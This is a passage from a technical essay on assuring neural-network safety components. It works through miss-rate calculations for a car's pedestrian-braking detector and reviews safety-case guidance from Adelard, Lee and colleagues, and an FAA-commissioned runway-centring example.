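$$P(\text{miss}) = w(1-c)m + (1-w)r = 0.005 \times 0.05 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.00035$$

That is 3.5 misses in 10,000 encounters, of which 2.5 come from outside the domain and about one from inside. If the team tests ten times as many encounters inside the domain, again without a miss, the total falls only to 2.6. No amount of testing there can bring it below 2.5. If the limit of one in 10,000 applies to every encounter, the car exceeds it even with a detector that is perfect inside its domain. With such a detector, the car would meet the limit only if the monitor caught at least 98% of encounters outside the domain.

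The assumption that the detector misses everyone outside its domain is pessimistic. If it misses only one in ten of these people, they add 0.25 in 10,000 instead of 2.5. But the team would need tests outside the domain to support that figure, and it may not have run any, because the detector isn't supposed to work there. The 95% is probably too high. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, each monitor caught only about a fifth of the network's errors, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. A simple sensor might be better at detecting a condition such as rain.

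Now suppose the tests left out people on mobility scooters. They make up 0.1% of encounters, and the detector misses 20% of them. This adds

$$0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$$

or two misses in 10,000, which brings the total to 5.5. The test results look exactly as good as before, because they contain no mobility scooters.

Someone who takes the behavioural view can fairly say that the team chose its tests badly. A random sample of 30,000 real encounters would include about 30 people on scooters, and the detector would miss about six of them. The chance of seeing no misses would be only 0.25%. But if the team uses volunteers or simulated figures to test a list of pedestrian types, the sample can contain only the types on the list. Understanding the network could help the team find missing types. If engineers discover that it relies on leg movement, they have a reason to think of people whose legs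 don't move, and to film some.

### Doubt about whether the tests apply

The calculation so far assumes that the test results tell the team something about the road. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance, $d$, that they don't carry over at all. Perhaps the network learned to recognise the test sites, or the installed software processes images differently. The assessor has no evidence about the miss rate in that case, so the cautious assumption is that the detector misses everyone:

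$$P(\text{miss}) \leq (1-d) \times 0.00055 + d \times 1 = 0.99 \times 0.00055 + 0.01 \approx 0.0105$$

A doubt of 1% has raised the bound from 5.5 in 10,000 to about 105 in 10,000, or roughly 1%:

| Source of misses | Added per 10,000 encounters | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested kinds of pedestrian, inside the domain | 1 | More tests of the same kind |
| Encounters outside the domain that the monitor doesn't catch | 2.5 | A better monitor |
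| People on mobility scooters, whom the tests left out | 2 | Discovering the gap |
| Test results don't carry over | 100 | Evidence about why they should |

The last row measures the assessor's uncertainty and doesn't predict the miss rate the cars will record. Either the results carry over and the cars miss about 5.5 pedestrians in 10,000, or they don't and the cars do much worse. The row also assumes an extreme worst case, a 100% miss rate if the results don't carry over. If that rate were 1%, the doubt would add only one miss in 10,000, but somebody would have to justify the 1%.

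More tests from the same source can't reduce this doubt, but understanding what the network responds to can. Suppose the 1% consists of three separate possibilities:

| Reason the results might not carry over | Chance before | New evidence | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the setting, such as zebra crossings | 0.6% | Removing the crossings from test frames makes no difference | 0.06% |
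| The installed detector differs from the one tested | 0.3% | Tests on the car's own hardware agree with the originals | 0.03% |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.1% | None | 0.1% |
| Total | 1% | | 0.19% |

These figures assume that each check would expose the problem, if it existed, nine times in ten. Two-thirds of the improvement comes from learning what the network responds to. Once an explanation has given someone a reason to suspect crossings, they can run the crossing check without examining the network's internals. The team doesn't have to explain every weight, but it needs good evidence about the dependencies that could make the network behave differently on the road than in the tests.

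Even after this work, the remaining 0.19% doubt could add 19 missed pedestrians in 10,000. The evidence about the network lowers the estimated chance of failure, and a guard can limit the consequences if the network does fail. If a radar would catch 99% of pedestrians even when the camera network had failed completely, the same doubt would add only 0.19 misses in 10,000.

A trial on public roads can also reduce the doubt. If carry-over had failed so badly that the detector missed everyone, the first pedestrian would reveal it. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula for possible faults also bounds the effect of less extreme failures. After 100 road encounters without a miss, a 1% doubt can add at most about 0.37 misses per 10,000 encounters, whatever the miss rate would be if carry-over had failed.

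So when the team can sample the conditions of use in advance, it can reduce its doubt without understanding the network. But the 100 encounters come from particular streets in a particular season. They reduce the doubt about next winter, or about a city the cars haven't visited, only if the network will respond in the same way under those conditions. Until the cars have driven in those conditions, the team needs some knowledge of what the network depends on to justify assuming that it will.

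### What current guidance asks for

Lee and colleagues reviewed how developers construct safety cases for AI and sorted the evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. Mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a system works inside, is only one of the seven options, so a developer could follow the scheme without claiming to understand the model.

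The review allows this flexibility because Lee and colleagues consider the internal mechanisms of large networks impossible to interpret in causal terms, so arguments that rely on understanding each component can't fully apply. Developers often compare the AI with the people or software already doing the job and argue that it is no worse. The safety case's reviewer must then ask how good the existing arrangement is, since in many cases nobody formally certified it.

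Adelard goes further and recommends a particular place to look for safety. It considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software, so the safety case should mainly justify the wider system, including the people in it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the same choice in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they urge engineers to concentrate on the safe use of AI instead of on making the AI itself safe. Adelard offers three possible top-level claims:

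- The system can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- Other parts of the system, or people, prevent the AI's failures from causing harm.
- The AI's failures could cause harm, but using it prevents greater harm, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

The last claim could make a large difference to the braking detector. Suppose drivers fail to brake in time in 20 out of 10,000 encounters. If a detector with the pessimistic 1% miss rate fails independently of the driver, both fail in only 0.2 encounters out of 10,000. The detector could therefore still be worth having as a backup, even with a miss rate a hundred times its limit. But if low sun causes a tenth of the drivers' failures and also blinds the camera, both fail in at least 2 encounters out of 10,000. The carmaker would also have to count injuries from ghost braking and check whether drivers pay less attention when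 they have the system.

Adelard still wants developers to understand the AI component adequately. They have to know its intended behaviour, the inputs on which it should work, what it does with unfamiliar data, its full range of outputs, and how its behaviour may change over time. These requirements concern definability and predictability, and developers can meet them without explaining how the network reaches its answers. Adelard also doubts that current explanation methods are accurate and understandable enough to help operators.

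The nuclear report deals with AI in general, whereas Paul and colleagues work through a single aviation example. They wrote their report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though it is not FAA policy. It describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system falls into the most demanding assurance category. The safety argument has to establish three "Overarching Properties":

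| Property | What the developers must show | How they would show it for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is what people actually want | Correct requirements, suitable training data, and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images |
| Correctness | The system does what its specification says in foreseeable conditions | Tests of the network on data kept separate from its development |
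| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm | A list of possible failures, each with a safeguard inside or outside the network |

The lack of understanding matters most for innocuity. In conventional software, engineers can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. Nobody can reliably divide a network into required and unrequired parts, so Paul and colleagues list ways in which the network could fail and require a safeguard against each. They conclude that no part of the network can then cause unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list is complete, which they acknowledge in a footnote is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world.

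The main safeguard is redundancy. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate network, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch networks that are wrong in different ways but not networks that all make the same mistake, which could easily happen at night if they had learned from the same images. Requiring different designs or training data would make a shared mistake less likely.

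Paul and colleagues end with open questions, and most of the figures in the braking calculation depend on the answers. They ask how to define an unfamiliar input well enough to build a filter, which determines how many outside encounters the monitor catches. They ask how to assign a failure probability to a network. They also ask how to check that a dataset represents a complex environment, and such a check might show a team that it had left out mobility scooters. Finally, they ask whether the safety argument could include some explanation of the network's design. Their three properties don't currently require one, so an assessor who doubted that the test results would carry over to a real runway would have to look for reassurance in the tests themselves and the safeguards around the network.
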